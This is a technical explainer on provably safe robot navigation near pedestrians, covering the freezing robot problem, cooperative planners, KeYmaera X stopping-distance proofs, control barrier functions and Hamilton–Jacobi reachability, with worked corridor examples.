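The calibration step in the 19-error example assumes that new errors arise in the same way as old ones. A robot that acts on its own forecasts can make this false. Suppose it collected the 19 errors while staying 2 m away from everybody, and people walked straight on. The resulting discs are small, so the robot now passes people at 70 cm. They swerve, slow down or stop to look at it, and errors that used to be 20 cm become 60 cm. The 90% rate no longer applies, because it was calibrated on people who had a robot 2 m away.

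If a designer recalibrates using new errors collected at the closer distance, the discs become larger and the robot keeps further away. People then walk straight again and the errors shrink, so recalibrating at this point brings back the small discs and the original problem.

Stratton and colleagues found that, at both sites, people walked faster when the robot took a less direct path. In Toulouse, people also took less direct paths when the robot moved faster. These correlations do not show who was reacting to whom, but a predictor trained on pedestrians without robots would miss both patterns.

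Adjusting the radius during operation helps because the bound by Guo and colleagues holds for any sequence of errors, including errors the robot provokes. However, the radius grows only after a forecast has missed. The bound also limits only the long-run average rate of misses, so the misses can all happen in the few seconds when the robot is close to someone.

### The freezing robot problem

If the regions around people are too large, the robot stops. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes unnecessary evasive movements.

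Worst-case regions produce this effect quickly. In a corridor 2 m wide, the disc around someone in the middle reaches both walls after 0.6 seconds. On an open floor with one person per 8 m², the discs' total area equals the floor area after one second. A robot that only has to be passively safe can often still creep forward, because it stops sooner when it moves slowly. At 0.2 m/s it stops in 0.2 seconds, during which a person covers 32 cm. This probably explains why the robot simulated by Liu and colleagues still averaged 0.05 m/s against the flow.

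Trautman and Krause argue that uncertainty is not the main cause of freezing, so more accurate forecasts would not be enough to prevent it. As *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) summarises the argument, a robot whose planner has no model of cooperation can freeze even if it knows everyone's path exactly. If three people walk abreast towards the robot and fill the corridor, a perfect forecast of where each would walk if the robot were not there leaves no gap. In practice one of them will usually drop back to let it through, but the robot can get past only if its planner takes that into account.

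*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) presents a planner that allows for people making room for the robot. It starts with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot, and assigns a low probability to any combination of paths that brings two of them too close together. It then picks the most probable combination, in which people may step aside a little, and the robot follows its path from that combination.

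Researchers tested the cooperative planner in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where the robot had to travel 6 m through the crowd. An operator stopped the robot whenever it came within 1 m of someone and neither was acting to avoid a collision, and these runs were counted as unsafe. The cooperative planner was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs, compared with 63% of 126 runs for a planner without a model of cooperation. A more cautious planner, which only adjusted its speed on a straight line, was never unsafe, but it could not get through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre.

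### Relying on courtesy

The cafeteria results support the claim that people make room, but a guarantee based on this claim depends on their willingness to do so. Even with the cooperative planner, an operator had to step in on almost one run in five. People also have to notice the robot to make room for it. Trautman and colleagues found that its original design, a low platform with a camera and a laptop, was almost invisible in a crowd, so they gave it a body, a head and a sun hat. One person who did notice the robot kept stepping in front of it as it turned to find a way out.

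Stratton and colleagues measured courtesy more directly. Their score is positive when someone's movement helps avoid a collision and negative when it makes the collision more direct. In Michigan, the robot scored 0.03 towards people, and people scored −0.04 towards the robot. In Toulouse, the scores were 0.18 and 0.02. On average, people left most of the avoiding to the robot. The researchers suspect that the small robot in Michigan was easier to ignore, though they could not separate the effect of its size from other differences between the sites.

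The assumption that people stay below a certain speed is wrong only when someone moves faster, which is rare indoors and which the robot can measure. Assuming that people will make way for the robot is much too unreliable for avoiding collisions, because they may be distracted, be carrying a tray or think the robot should give way. That assumption is reasonable for reaching a goal, where the robot merely arrives late if people do not cooperate.

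### Forecasts for progress, limits for safety

A robot can use forecasts to choose an efficient path and still base its safety on physical limits. *HumanHalo* (Schaefer, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller of this kind for a small drone, which plans one second ahead every 0.025 seconds. Learned forecasts of the person's movement affect only the cost that the planner minimises. The safety constraint uses the present positions of the person's joints and fixed limits on speed and acceleration. For the first 0.2 seconds, the region the person could occupy consists of 14 shapes that follow the body, and after that it is a single wide cylinder.

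Liu and colleagues require the robot's braking path to avoid the person's region entirely. HumanHalo's constraint is more permissive. For each possible next command, the controller computes all the places the drone could reach afterwards. It rejects the command if, at some moment in the next second, all of those places lie inside the person's region. If only some of them do, the drone can still reach a place outside the region.

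This makes the drone less cautious but weakens the guarantee, because a free place at every moment does not ensure that a single path connects those places. Schaefer and colleagues prove that the drone is safe for the next 0.025 seconds, provided that the person keeps to the limits and the drone's model and measurements are exact. After that, it is safe only if the planner finds a permitted command at every later step. They assume this rather than prove it, because a proof would need the reachable sets of the drone and person as one combined system, which would take too much computation here. In their experiments, the planner failed to find such a command only in exceptional cases, such as a gross tracking error or a start right next to the person.

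The simulations replayed 50 recorded human motions and measured how often the drone stayed at least 0.5 m from the person. The "wrong forecast" runs added a random drift to the person's velocity. In the corridor runs, the person stood in the drone's way in a 2 m wide passage, where the ceiling was too low for the drone to fly over them.

| Method | Accurate forecast | Wrong forecast | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
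| No safety constraint | 94% | 92% | 14% |
| Distance from the forecast position | 94% | 90% | not tested |
| Planner with a control barrier function, a method that a later section explains | 100% | 96% | 62% |
| HumanHalo | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A constraint built on the forecast was no better than no constraint, even when the forecast was accurate. HumanHalo kept its distance in every run but reached the goal in only 82% of the corridor runs. Fifty runs without a failure are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. In eight real flights of about a minute each, the drone followed a walking person at roughly 3 m, and nobody had to intervene.

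The simulations assumed a maximum speed of 1 m/s and a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² for human movement. The resulting regions contained every joint position in the recorded motions, but the person in the corridor example, who moves at 1.6 m/s, would exceed the speed limit. Schaefer and colleagues treat these limits as a setting that the designer can raise, which makes the drone fly more slowly. Because the human motions were replayed from recordings, the people could not react to the drone by making room for it, jumping aside in alarm or trying to grab it.

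## Proving that a robot always stops in time

Mitsch and colleagues derived a distance rule that gives a robot passive safety if nobody moves faster than V. They proved the rule correct in differential dynamic logic (dL) with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. Under this rule, the corridor robot at 1 m/s may accelerate only while the nearest person is more than 2.36 m away.

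### The corridor as a program

In dL, engineers describe a hybrid system as a hybrid program, which they build from a few kinds of statement.

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := θ | Set x to the value θ |
| x := ∗ | Set x to any number at all |
| ?F | Test: continue only if F is true |
| α; β | Run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α∗ | Repeat α any number of times, including none |
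| {x′ = θ & Q} | Let x change according to the equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |

In a version simplified to one dimension, the passive safety model is

(person; robot; motion)∗

with these three parts:

person: w := ∗; ?(−V ≤ w ≤ V)

robot: (a := −b) ∪ (?(v = 0); a := 0) ∪ (?safe; a := A)

motion: t := 0; {p′ = v, v′ = a, q′ = w, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 and t ≤ ε}

Each pass through the loop is one round of the corridor model. The robot may always brake fully. It may also remain stopped if it is already at rest, or accelerate fully if the condition "safe" holds. The clock t limits each round to ε seconds.

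Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides (2013) explain in *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* that the analysis leaves out any run that fails a test, rather than treating the failure as a crash. For example, the program "?(a > 5); b := 3" has no runs when a is 5 or less.

This convention can make a useless model provably safe. Suppose the robot could only accelerate, and only when "safe" holds. Whenever a person came too near, the test would fail and the analysis would discard the run, so no collision would ever appear, even though a real robot would still be moving and could hit the person. The model avoids this problem by letting the robot brake without passing a test, so the robot has a permitted option at every decision, whatever the person does.

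The full model covers an open floor. When the robot accelerates, it also chooses a new curve. A curve with a very large radius approximates a straight line. To handle several people, the model lets q jump to any position that passes the distance test. The proof has to hold for every such position, so it also holds for that of the nearest person.

If "model" stands for this whole program, the theorem reads

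start → [model](v ≠ 0 → ‖p − q‖ > 0)

The program may end after any number of rounds and at any moment within a round, so a property that holds after all runs (the meaning of the square brackets) holds at every instant of the motion. Part of the starting condition is that the robot is at rest.

### How much distance the robot needs

The condition "safe" has to allow for the worst case, in which the person walks straight at the robot just as it begins to accelerate. The robot cannot react for ε seconds. In that time it covers vε + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε. Braking from that speed takes another (v + Aε)²/2b. The sum of the two distances is

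v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The term v²/2b is the braking distance from the present speed. The rest is the distance the robot covers while accelerating for one more interval, plus the extra braking distance that the added speed requires.

From the decision to the standstill, ε + (v + Aε)/b seconds pass. A person moving at top speed covers V times as many metres:

Vv/b + (A/b + 1)εV

Adding the two distances gives the condition for accelerating:

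‖p − q‖ > v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

| Term | What it allows for | Corridor robot at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| v²/2b | The robot's braking distance | 0.50 m |
| Vv/b | The person's movement during that braking | 1.60 m |
| (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)) | One interval without a new decision | 0.26 m |
| Total | | 2.36 m |

For an obstacle that never moves, V is zero and the robot needs only 0.60 m. For a moving person, passive friendly safety adds the 1.44 m they need to stop if they react within 0.5 s and slow at 2 m/s², for a total of 3.80 m.

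Designers can use the formula to compare improvements. A computer that decides twice as often would shorten the distance the corridor robot needs by 13 cm. Brakes twice as strong would shorten it by 1.11 m, mainly because the person would have less time to approach. Lengthening the control loop to half a second would increase the distance to 4.95 m.

The formula also gives the highest speed at which the robot may still accelerate when the nearest person is a given distance away. At 1 m, this speed is 0.44 m/s. A robot at rest may set off whenever the nearest person is more than 16 cm away. This distance is enough for passive safety because the robot reaches only 5 cm/s before its next decision and can then stop almost at once. It still seems alarmingly close, so a designer who wants people to feel comfortable has to add a larger margin.

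The original dynamic window algorithm leaves out the reaction time. It allows a robot to travel at 1 m/s with a wall 0.5 m away, which is only the braking distance. If the robot holds that speed for another 0.05 s, the wall is 0.45 m away and the robot can no longer stop in time. Mitsch and colleagues found the missing distance through their proofs.

### Reasoning about one round at a time

The robot may go through millions of rounds, so nobody can check each one. The proof instead uses a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that each round preserves. If the invariant also implies safety, the robot is safe after any number of rounds.

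The safety property itself does not work as an invariant. A robot moving at 1 m/s with a person 10 cm ahead satisfies "if the robot is moving, the distance is more than zero", but it will not satisfy it for long. Mitsch and colleagues therefore use a stronger condition, which includes the room for braking:

v ≠ 0 → ‖p − q‖ > v²/2b + Vv/b

At 1 m/s, this condition requires a distance of 2.10 m. It holds at the start because the robot is at rest, and it implies safety because the right-hand side is never negative. The remaining step is to prove that one round preserves the condition.

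A rule of dL splits this task by the robot's options. The formula [α ∪ β]P is true exactly when [α]P and [β]P are both true, so the prover can check braking, staying at rest and accelerating separately.

**Braking.** After t seconds of braking, the gap has shrunk by at most vt − bt²/2 + Vt. The required distance has shrunk by exactly that amount, because the slower robot needs less room. Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s and the gap is 2.20 m, which is 10 cm more than the invariant requires. After 0.05 s of braking, with the person approaching at full speed, the gap is 2.07 m and the requirement is 1.97 m, so the margin is still 10 cm.

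**Staying at rest.** The speed remains zero, so the invariant holds wherever the person goes.

When the robot accelerates, the required distance grows while the gap shrinks. The test "safe" allows for both changes over a full interval ε, and a shorter interval uses less of the margin.

The robot can always brake safely because each earlier decision has left enough room. This also explains why the test applies only to acceleration. At a gap of 2.20 m the corridor robot fails the test and has to brake, but it is not in danger.

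### Curves without sines and cosines

In the corridor, the prover can solve the equations and write the robot's position as p + vt + at²/2. On an open floor, the robot drives along arcs, and the solutions contain sines and cosines. Arithmetic with these functions is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every question about it. Mitsch and colleagues avoid this problem by not solving the equations.

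They represent the robot's direction as an arrow of length 1 with components d₁ and d₂. When the robot turns at a rate ω, the arrow changes according to

d₁′ = −ωd₂

d₂′ = ωd₁

A differential invariant is a condition that mathematicians can prove from such rates of change alone. The square of the arrow's length is d₁² + d₂², which changes at the rate 2d₁(−ωd₂) + 2d₂(ωd₁) = 0. So an arrow that starts with length 1 keeps that length, however the robot steers.

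The robot's first coordinate changes at the rate vd₁. Since d₁ lies between −1 and 1, the coordinate changes no faster than v in either direction. The distance the robot drives along its curve grows at the rate v, so the coordinate cannot change by more than the distance driven. The same holds for the other coordinate. The robot therefore stays inside a square that is centered on its starting point and twice as wide as the distance driven.

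The person likewise stays inside a square with half-width Vt. In one interval of the corridor example, the half-widths are 5.1 cm for the robot and 8 cm for the person. The rest of the proof uses only these bounds on position, so it covers every path in the model without calculating any of them.

The test "safe" measures distance as the larger of the two coordinate differences. This measure simplifies the arithmetic but makes the robot more cautious, because it can underestimate the true distance by a factor of up to √2. For example, a person 3.3 m away along a diagonal counts as only 2.33 m away, so the robot has to brake.

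The basic condition is most cautious on tight turns. Mitsch and colleagues give the example of a robot with a reaction time of 1 s driving at 4 m/s around a circle 2 m in circumference. It goes round twice before its next decision and never gets more than 0.64 m from where it started, but the basic condition requires room for 4 m of travel. For such cases they prove that a second condition is safe, which lets the robot proceed if the person cannot reach the circle before the robot has stopped.

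### What the prover checks

KeYmaera X breaks the program down step by step until only formulas about real numbers remain. For instance, the claim [x := 1 + 1](x = 2) becomes 1 + 1 = 2. An algorithm called quantifier elimination can then decide whether each formula is true, provided the formula uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and comparison. This can take a long time when there are many variables.

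People still have to supply the ideas, above all the invariants. For the passive safety theorem, Mitsch and colleagues wrote a 12-line proof script. KeYmaera X expanded it into 51,956 steps in 268 seconds, 229 seconds of which went to arithmetic. The proof of passive orientation safety took about 17 minutes.

A long computer proof is only as trustworthy as the program that checks it. According to KIT's *KeYmaera X Theorem Prover for Hybrid Systems*, all reasoning that could let a false result pass is in a core of about 2,000 lines of code. The rest of KeYmaera X searches for proofs, and a mistake there can waste time but cannot make the core accept a false step. Researchers also checked the theory behind the core with two other provers, Isabelle and Coq.

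The arithmetic is a weaker point, because KeYmaera X passes it to separate programs. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), which applies the prover to software for self-driving vehicles, describes using the Wolfram Engine for this. An error in that engine could cause KeYmaera X to accept a false result, however small the core is.

Sometimes a proof attempt fails because the design is wrong. Kouskoulas and colleagues describe an experimental robot for surgery at the base of the skull, where surgeon and robot hold the same tool. The surgeon moves the tool freely until it nears a boundary that the team set before the operation. The software then slows the tool's movement towards the boundary and should stop the tool there. KeYmaera's *Case Study* on mobile and surgical robots reports that researchers proved the original algorithm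 unsafe in general and worked out what could go wrong. They then developed a new algorithm and proved it safe for all inputs.

### Finer control and several people

In the basic model, a moving robot can only accelerate fully or brake fully, which would be unpleasant for people nearby. Mitsch and colleagues proved a refined version in which the robot may choose any acceleration a between −b and A, and the condition uses a in place of A. To hold its speed at 1 m/s, the corridor robot needs 2.23 m instead of 2.36 m, and to brake at half strength it needs 2.16 m. It can slow down gradually as someone approaches and brake fully only when the last few centimetres of margin remain.

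If the robot would come to rest before the interval ends, the condition would include reverse motion for the remaining time and underestimate the distance the robot needs. In that case, Mitsch and colleagues instead use −v²/2a − Vv/a, which counts the movement of robot and person only until the robot stops.

Another version tracks each person separately and gives each a top speed. If the robot's sensors can distinguish a runner at 4 m/s from people walking at 1.6 m/s, the robot has to keep 5.0 m from the runner but only 2.36 m from the others. This proof uses an extension of dL that can express statements about any number of objects. KeYmaera X did not support the extension at the time, so Mitsch and colleagues used its predecessor, KeYmaera.

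Allowing people to change velocity several times within one interval requires no extra distance, because a person with top speed V can get no further than Vt in t seconds, however often they turn.

### Sensor errors and weak brakes

So far we have assumed that the robot measures its position and speed exactly and that its brakes always deliver b. Mitsch and colleagues drop these assumptions one at a time. In each case the model allows any error up to a fixed limit, and the controller has to assume the worst error.

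| Problem | Change to the condition | Corridor robot at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.36 m |
| The robot's measured position is off by up to 0.1 m | Add 0.1 m | 2.46 m |
| Its measured speed is off by up to 0.1 m/s | Use the measured speed plus 0.1 m/s | 2.64 m |
| Its brakes may deliver only half of b | Replace b by b/2 | 4.59 m |

To account for error in the person's measured position, the designer can enlarge the person's outline by the largest possible error.

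Weak brakes matter much more than the sensor errors in this example. They double the robot's braking distance and give the person twice as long to approach. The condition keeps the full acceleration A because the worst combination is a robot that speeds up on a dry floor and then has to brake on a wet one. If a designer allows for a wet floor, the guarantee still holds there, but the robot has to keep almost twice the distance on dry floors too, unless it can detect whether the floor is wet.

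Real robots have all three problems at once. Making all three changes to the formula gives a plausible safe distance of 5.24 m, but each theorem covers only one of the problems. A guarantee for the combination needs a new proof, which would probably follow the same pattern.

The guarantee also requires limits that are never exceeded. Many sensors' errors are usually small but occasionally large, with no clear maximum. For these, Mitsch and colleagues suggest using a statistical bound, such as one that holds for about 95% of measurements. The theorem is still correct, but it no longer applies to every decision, so the guarantee becomes a probability of safety.

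### Proving that the robot arrives

A controller that always brakes would satisfy the passive safety theorem, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that their robots can reach a destination. For these proofs they needed a quantity that shows progress with every round, the opposite of an invariant.

Their simplest case is a robot on a straight, empty lane that has to stop inside a goal region. Near the goal it may not exceed an approach speed G, and the region must be longer than

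Gε + G²/2b

The region must be longer than the distance the robot covers before it reacts to having entered it, plus the robot's braking distance. At an approach speed of 0.5 m/s, the corridor robot needs a region longer than 15 cm. The proof shows that some run enters the region and that no run overshoots it. It measures progress by the number of further rounds the robot needs at its present speed.

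In the version with a deadline, the robot may not delay unnecessarily, and it reaches the region in time in every run. The deadline has to allow for accelerating to speed G, driving to the region at that speed, braking, and one reaction time. If the region begins 10 m away and G is 0.5 m/s, these add up to 21.05 seconds.

Other people make the problem harder. In the intersection model, the robot's path crosses another party's path at a single point. The other party may speed up or slow down but never drops below a minimum speed, which must be greater than zero. The theorem has two halves:

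start → [model](robot and other party are never at the crossing point together) and ⟨model⟩(the robot is past the crossing point)

The square brackets mean that no run leads to a collision at the crossing point, while the angle brackets mean only that at least one run gets the robot across. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a robot that waits forever even though the way is clear.

The proof that the robot arrives has two stages. First, the robot waits for the other party, which must eventually pass the crossing point because it never moves slower than a minimum speed. Then the robot accelerates and crosses. If a person is 4 m from the crossing point and never slower than 0.5 m/s, the first stage takes at most 8 seconds. A robot waiting 2 m from the point then needs up to 2.05 seconds more if it accelerates fully as soon as it notices that the way is clear. Mitsch and colleagues prove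 in a second theorem that a robot that accelerates this way always meets the deadline.

The minimum speed is an assumption about progress, but the proof that nobody collides also depends on it. The rules let the robot keep its speed if the other party, moving at the minimum speed or faster, will have passed before the robot arrives. Suppose a person stops on the crossing point to read a message while the robot is 3 m away. The model assumes that the person will move on at once and be gone in 3 seconds, so the robot may keep driving. The same reasoning applies at every later decision, so the rules never make the robot brake.

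The basic passive safety controller would stop for this person, because it does not rely on people to keep moving. The intersection rules let the robot cross more readily but remove part of that protection. They may suit vehicles at a junction, but they are a poor choice around pedestrians unless another component checks that people keep moving.

These theorems about arrival cover motion along straight lines. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) extends the approach to a vehicle that accelerates in two dimensions and follows widened paths made of arcs and straight lines. It proves both safety and liveness in KeYmaera X.

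### Numbers outside the proof

KeYmaera X checked the formula for the safe distance, but not the tables in which Mitsch and colleagues list values for particular robots. Several of these values are wrong. For the corridor robot moving at 1 m/s near people who move at up to 1 m/s, the passive safety formula gives 1.70 m, but the tables in both the 2016 preprint and the 2017 journal version list 0.61 m.

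All five distances in that table are actually those for stationary obstacles. They also appear, correctly, in the table for static safety.

| Speed v | A | b | V | ε | Printed distance | Distance from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s | 0.05 s | 0.61 m | 1.70 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s | 0.025 s | 0.28 m | 0.80 m |
| 2 m/s | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s | 0.1 s | 1.42 m | 3.82 m |
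| 1 m/s | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 1 m/s | 0.05 s | 0.33 m | 0.90 m |
| 1 m/s | 2 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s | 0.05 s | 0.66 m | 2.96 m |

If an engineer copied the first figure into a robot's software, the robot could still accelerate with a person 0.62 m away and walking towards it at 1 m/s. It would then hit them about a third of a second later while moving at almost 0.8 m/s, even if it braked fully from its next decision onwards.

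The neighbouring table, which lists the highest permitted speeds, also has errors. For a distance of 1.25 m, it swaps the values for two robots. The one with weaker brakes and faster people around it is listed at 1.3 m/s, although the formula allows only 0.4 m/s. For a distance of 0.25 m, the table lists the same robot at 1 m/s, but the formula does not allow it to move at all.

A careful reader could notice the problem just by comparing the two tables. In one, the first robot needs 0.61 m to stop from 1 m/s, but in the other, it is limited to 0.77 m/s even when it has 1.25 m to stop.

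People can also introduce errors when they copy formulas into an article. The preprint's starting condition for static safety does not require any distance between robot and obstacle. A robot that starts touching a wall satisfies this condition but violates static safety immediately, so the theorem is false as printed. The journal version adds the missing requirement.

None of these slips affects the passive safety theorem, but similar slips in the numbers or formulas in a robot's software could make the robot unsafe. Engineers can reduce this risk by having a program calculate the distances, or by using runtime monitors, described in a later section, that KeYmaera X generates from the proved model. Even then, somebody has to enter the right values for A, b, ε and V.

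## Safe sets, barrier functions and safety filters

The loop invariant of the stopping proof describes the combinations of gap and speed from which the corridor robot can still stop in time. Control engineers start by looking for a set of states like this one, which the robot can always stay in. They then build a safety filter, which passes on a planner's command if it would keep the robot in the set and changes it otherwise.

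### Staying inside a set

A set of states is forward invariant if every motion that starts in the set stays in it forever. Whether a robot stays in a set depends on its commands, so engineers look for sets that some controller can make forward invariant. As in the stopping proof, the states with a gap greater than zero do not form such a set, because in some of them the robot does not have enough room to brake.

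It is convenient to describe the set by a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. For a robot and a person approaching each other head-on with a gap d between them, the loop invariant gives

h = d − v²/2b − Vv/b

The function h is the gap that would remain if the robot braked fully from now on and the person walked straight at it until it stopped. At 1 m/s the corridor robot needs 2.10 m, so h is 0.90 m when the current gap is 3 m.

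Since h changes continuously, the robot can leave the set only by crossing the boundary, where h = 0. In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo proved that it is enough to look there. If h is smooth and its slope is not zero on the boundary, the set is forward invariant exactly when

h′ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers rediscovered this result several times, including in the 2000s, when they wanted to verify hybrid systems.

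In the corridor, the gap shrinks at a rate of at most v + V, and the robot's speed changes at the rate a. In the worst case, therefore,

h′ = −(v + V)(1 + a/b)

When the robot brakes fully, a = −b and the second bracket is zero, so h does not decrease as long as the person keeps within the speed limit. The robot can therefore always stay in the set by braking.

When someone walks up to a robot at rest, h falls, and the robot cannot brake any further to prevent it. Passive safety allows this, so the condition on h has to hold only while the robot is moving or about to start moving.

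### Control barrier functions

Nagumo's condition restricts the robot only at the boundary of the set, so a controller could satisfy it by driving at full speed until h reaches zero and then braking as hard as possible. An early version of the theory required h′ ≥ 0 everywhere, which is much too strict. The corridor robot would have to brake fully whenever it moved, even with the nearest person 20 m away.

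The modern condition lies between these extremes:

h′ ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses, though the general theory also allows other increasing functions of h in place of αh. The value of h may fall quickly well inside the set, only slowly near the boundary, and not at all on the boundary. A control barrier function is a function h for which some allowed command satisfies this condition in every safe state. If the controller always uses such a command, h after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

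Putting the worst-case h′ into the condition gives a limit on the corridor robot's acceleration:

a ≤ b(αh/(v + V) − 1)

With a gap of 3 m and α = 1, the limit is −0.65 m/s², so the robot has to brake. With α = 5 it is +0.73 m/s², so the robot may speed up. The state is equally safe in both cases, but the larger α lets the robot use up its margin faster.

| α | Limit at a gap of 3 m | Gap needed to hold 1 m/s | Gap needed to accelerate fully from 1 m/s |
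|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | brake at 0.65 m/s² or more | 4.70 m | 7.30 m |
| 5 | accelerate at up to 0.73 m/s² | 2.62 m | 3.14 m |
| 20 | accelerate fully | 2.23 m | 2.36 m |

A small α makes the robot slow down early and gently. If a person keeps coming at full speed, braking rises from zero to about 0.6 m/s² over one second for α = 1, but within 0.2 seconds for α = 5. However, a small α also makes the robot react to people who are far away and may never come near. With α = 1, a stationary robot is not allowed to start moving while anyone is within 1.6 m, compared with 0.32 m for α = 5.

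### Changing a command as little as possible

A planner proposes a command and need not use h to do so. The filter then picks the command closest to the proposal from all those that satisfy the barrier condition. In the corridor, with α = 5 and a gap of 3 m, the filter passes a proposed acceleration of 0.5 m/s² unchanged and reduces a proposed 1 m/s² to 0.73 m/s².

If the command has several components, the filter sends the permitted command with the smallest squared distance from the proposed one. For most robot models h′ depends linearly on the command, so the permitted commands lie on one side of a straight line or plane. This makes the problem a quadratic program, which a computer can solve very quickly. Suppose the robot could also accelerate sideways, and with α = 1 and a person 3 m straight ahead, the planner's command was 0.5 m/s² forwards and 0.3 m/s² to the left. The filter would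 replace the forward acceleration with braking at 0.65 m/s² and leave the sideways acceleration unchanged.

Ames and colleagues also add a second condition to the filter, which requires the robot to make progress toward a goal. If the two conditions conflict, the filter relaxes the progress condition but still enforces the barrier condition, so the robot stays in the safe set but reaches its goal later.

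With several people, each one sets a separate limit on the robot's acceleration, and the filter applies the lowest. The corridor model always has a permitted command, because full braking keeps every person's h from falling.

### Finding a suitable function

The theory doesn't specify which h to use, and plausible choices can fail. For example, if h is the gap itself, its worst-case rate of change is −(v + V). This doesn't depend on the command a, so no command can affect whether the condition holds at that instant.

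Another possible function is h = d − τv, which Ames and colleagues use for adaptive cruise control. It is based on the driver's rule of keeping a fixed number of seconds behind the car in front. With τ = 2 seconds, a corridor robot moving at 1 m/s reaches the boundary of this set when the person is 2 m away. At that point, full braking reduces τv by 2 m/s, but the gap closes at 2.6 m/s, so h becomes negative and the function is not a valid barrier. With τ = 2.6 seconds it is valid for speeds up to 1 m/s, although at that speed it requires a gap of 2.6 m when 2.1 m would be enough.

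Ames and colleagues describe a more systematic method. The designer picks an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and defines h as the smallest clearance that would occur if the robot started it now. For full braking in the corridor, with clearance measured until the robot stops, this h is exactly the one in the loop invariant. For complicated robots, a computer would have to simulate the manoeuvre at every decision and also work out how h changes with each state variable, which takes more computation as the number of variables grows.

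### Commands that last until the next decision

The barrier condition assumes that the controller adjusts its command continuously, but a real robot holds each command until its next decision, so checking the condition only at decision times does not guarantee safety. For example, suppose the corridor robot has a slow control loop of half a second, with α = 5 and a gap of 3 m. The filter permits an acceleration of 0.73 m/s². Half a second later, the gap is 1.61 m and the robot is moving at 1.37 m/s. Even if it then brakes fully, it hits the approaching person at about 0.76 m/s.

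The remedy is to demand a little more at each decision than the continuous condition does. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, compare several such margins. Earlier methods bounded how far the whole state could move before the next decision, and made sure that the continuous condition stayed true throughout. Breeden and colleagues instead bound how fast h′ itself can fall. In the notation used here, their condition is

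h′ ≥ −γh/ε + εη/2

where ε is the time between decisions, η is the greatest rate at which h′ can fall, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that plays the part of α. They prove that this needs at most half the margin of their improved version of the earlier approach.

For the corridor robot, with the person coming straight at it, η is 2 m/s². If γ = 1, the robot may accelerate fully from 1 m/s when the gap is at least 2.36 m, the same distance as in the stopping proof. Because the robot makes decisions only at intervals, it may have to keep out of a strip just inside the boundary. The strip's width grows with the square of the interval, from 2.5 mm at 0.05 seconds to 25 cm at 0.5 seconds.

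*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves a weaker result, that the robot stays within a set slightly larger than the original if the errors from holding a command are small enough. This prevents collisions only if the designer left some room between the original set and a collision.

### A game against the worst-case person

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the safe set, so the designer does not have to supply a barrier function. It treats the encounter as a two-player game in which the robot chooses commands to keep the gap as large as possible and the person moves to make it as small as possible. As Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, the person also knows the robot's command at each instant before choosing how to move. A guarantee has to cover the worst movement a person could make, even though real people do not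 behave this way.

The solution is a value function, which gives the smallest gap that will occur from each state within a chosen time if both players play perfectly. If the value is positive, the robot can avoid contact for that long, whatever the person does. If it is zero or negative, the person can force a collision. The value function also gives a best command for the robot in each state.

The outcome depends on when the game ends. In an endless game in the corridor, the robot always loses because the person is faster. If the game ends when the robot stops, in line with passive safety, the robot's best strategy is to brake fully and the person's is to walk straight at it. The value function is then the same h as before.

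Most robots have no such formula, so a computer fills in a table over a grid of states. It starts with the present gap g(x) in each state x, and then repeatedly applies the rule

new value at x = the smaller of g(x) and (max over commands)(min over the person's moves) of the old value a short time later

Each pass extends the game by that short time. As the time step shrinks toward zero, the rule becomes a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, a type of partial differential equation.

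The table grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid values for each variable, a table for gap and speed needs 10,000 entries. Four variables need 100 million entries, or 400 megabytes at four bytes each, and six need a trillion, or 4 terabytes. Bansal and colleagues review ways to handle this growth. Some systems split into smaller parts that a computer can solve separately, which made exact results possible for a drone model with ten state variables. Neural networks can approximate the value function in much less memory, but only some of these approximations come with guarantees. Faster hardware also helps. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a graphics processor.

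The two methods are closely related. Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert (2025) prove in *Viscosity CBFs* that if barrier functions may have kinks, they are exactly the value functions of a modified game in which α sets how fast the robot may use up its margin. They also show that the larger of two valid barrier functions is itself valid, so if one describes escape by braking and the other by swerving, the robot needs only one of them to be positive. The smaller of the two is not always valid, because a robot may be able to avoid each of two people separately but have no command that avoids both.

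### When no command satisfies the condition

In the corridor model, full braking is always permitted as long as h starts at zero or above. In practice h can become negative, for instance because someone runs, the floor is wet or a sensor detects a person late. The condition h′ ≥ −αh then requires h to rise. Ames and colleagues count this as an advantage because it drives the system back into the safe set. But while the person approaches at full speed, the corridor robot would have to brake harder than its maximum b to make h rise. The quadratic program then has no solution, and the designer has to decide beforehand what the robot should do.

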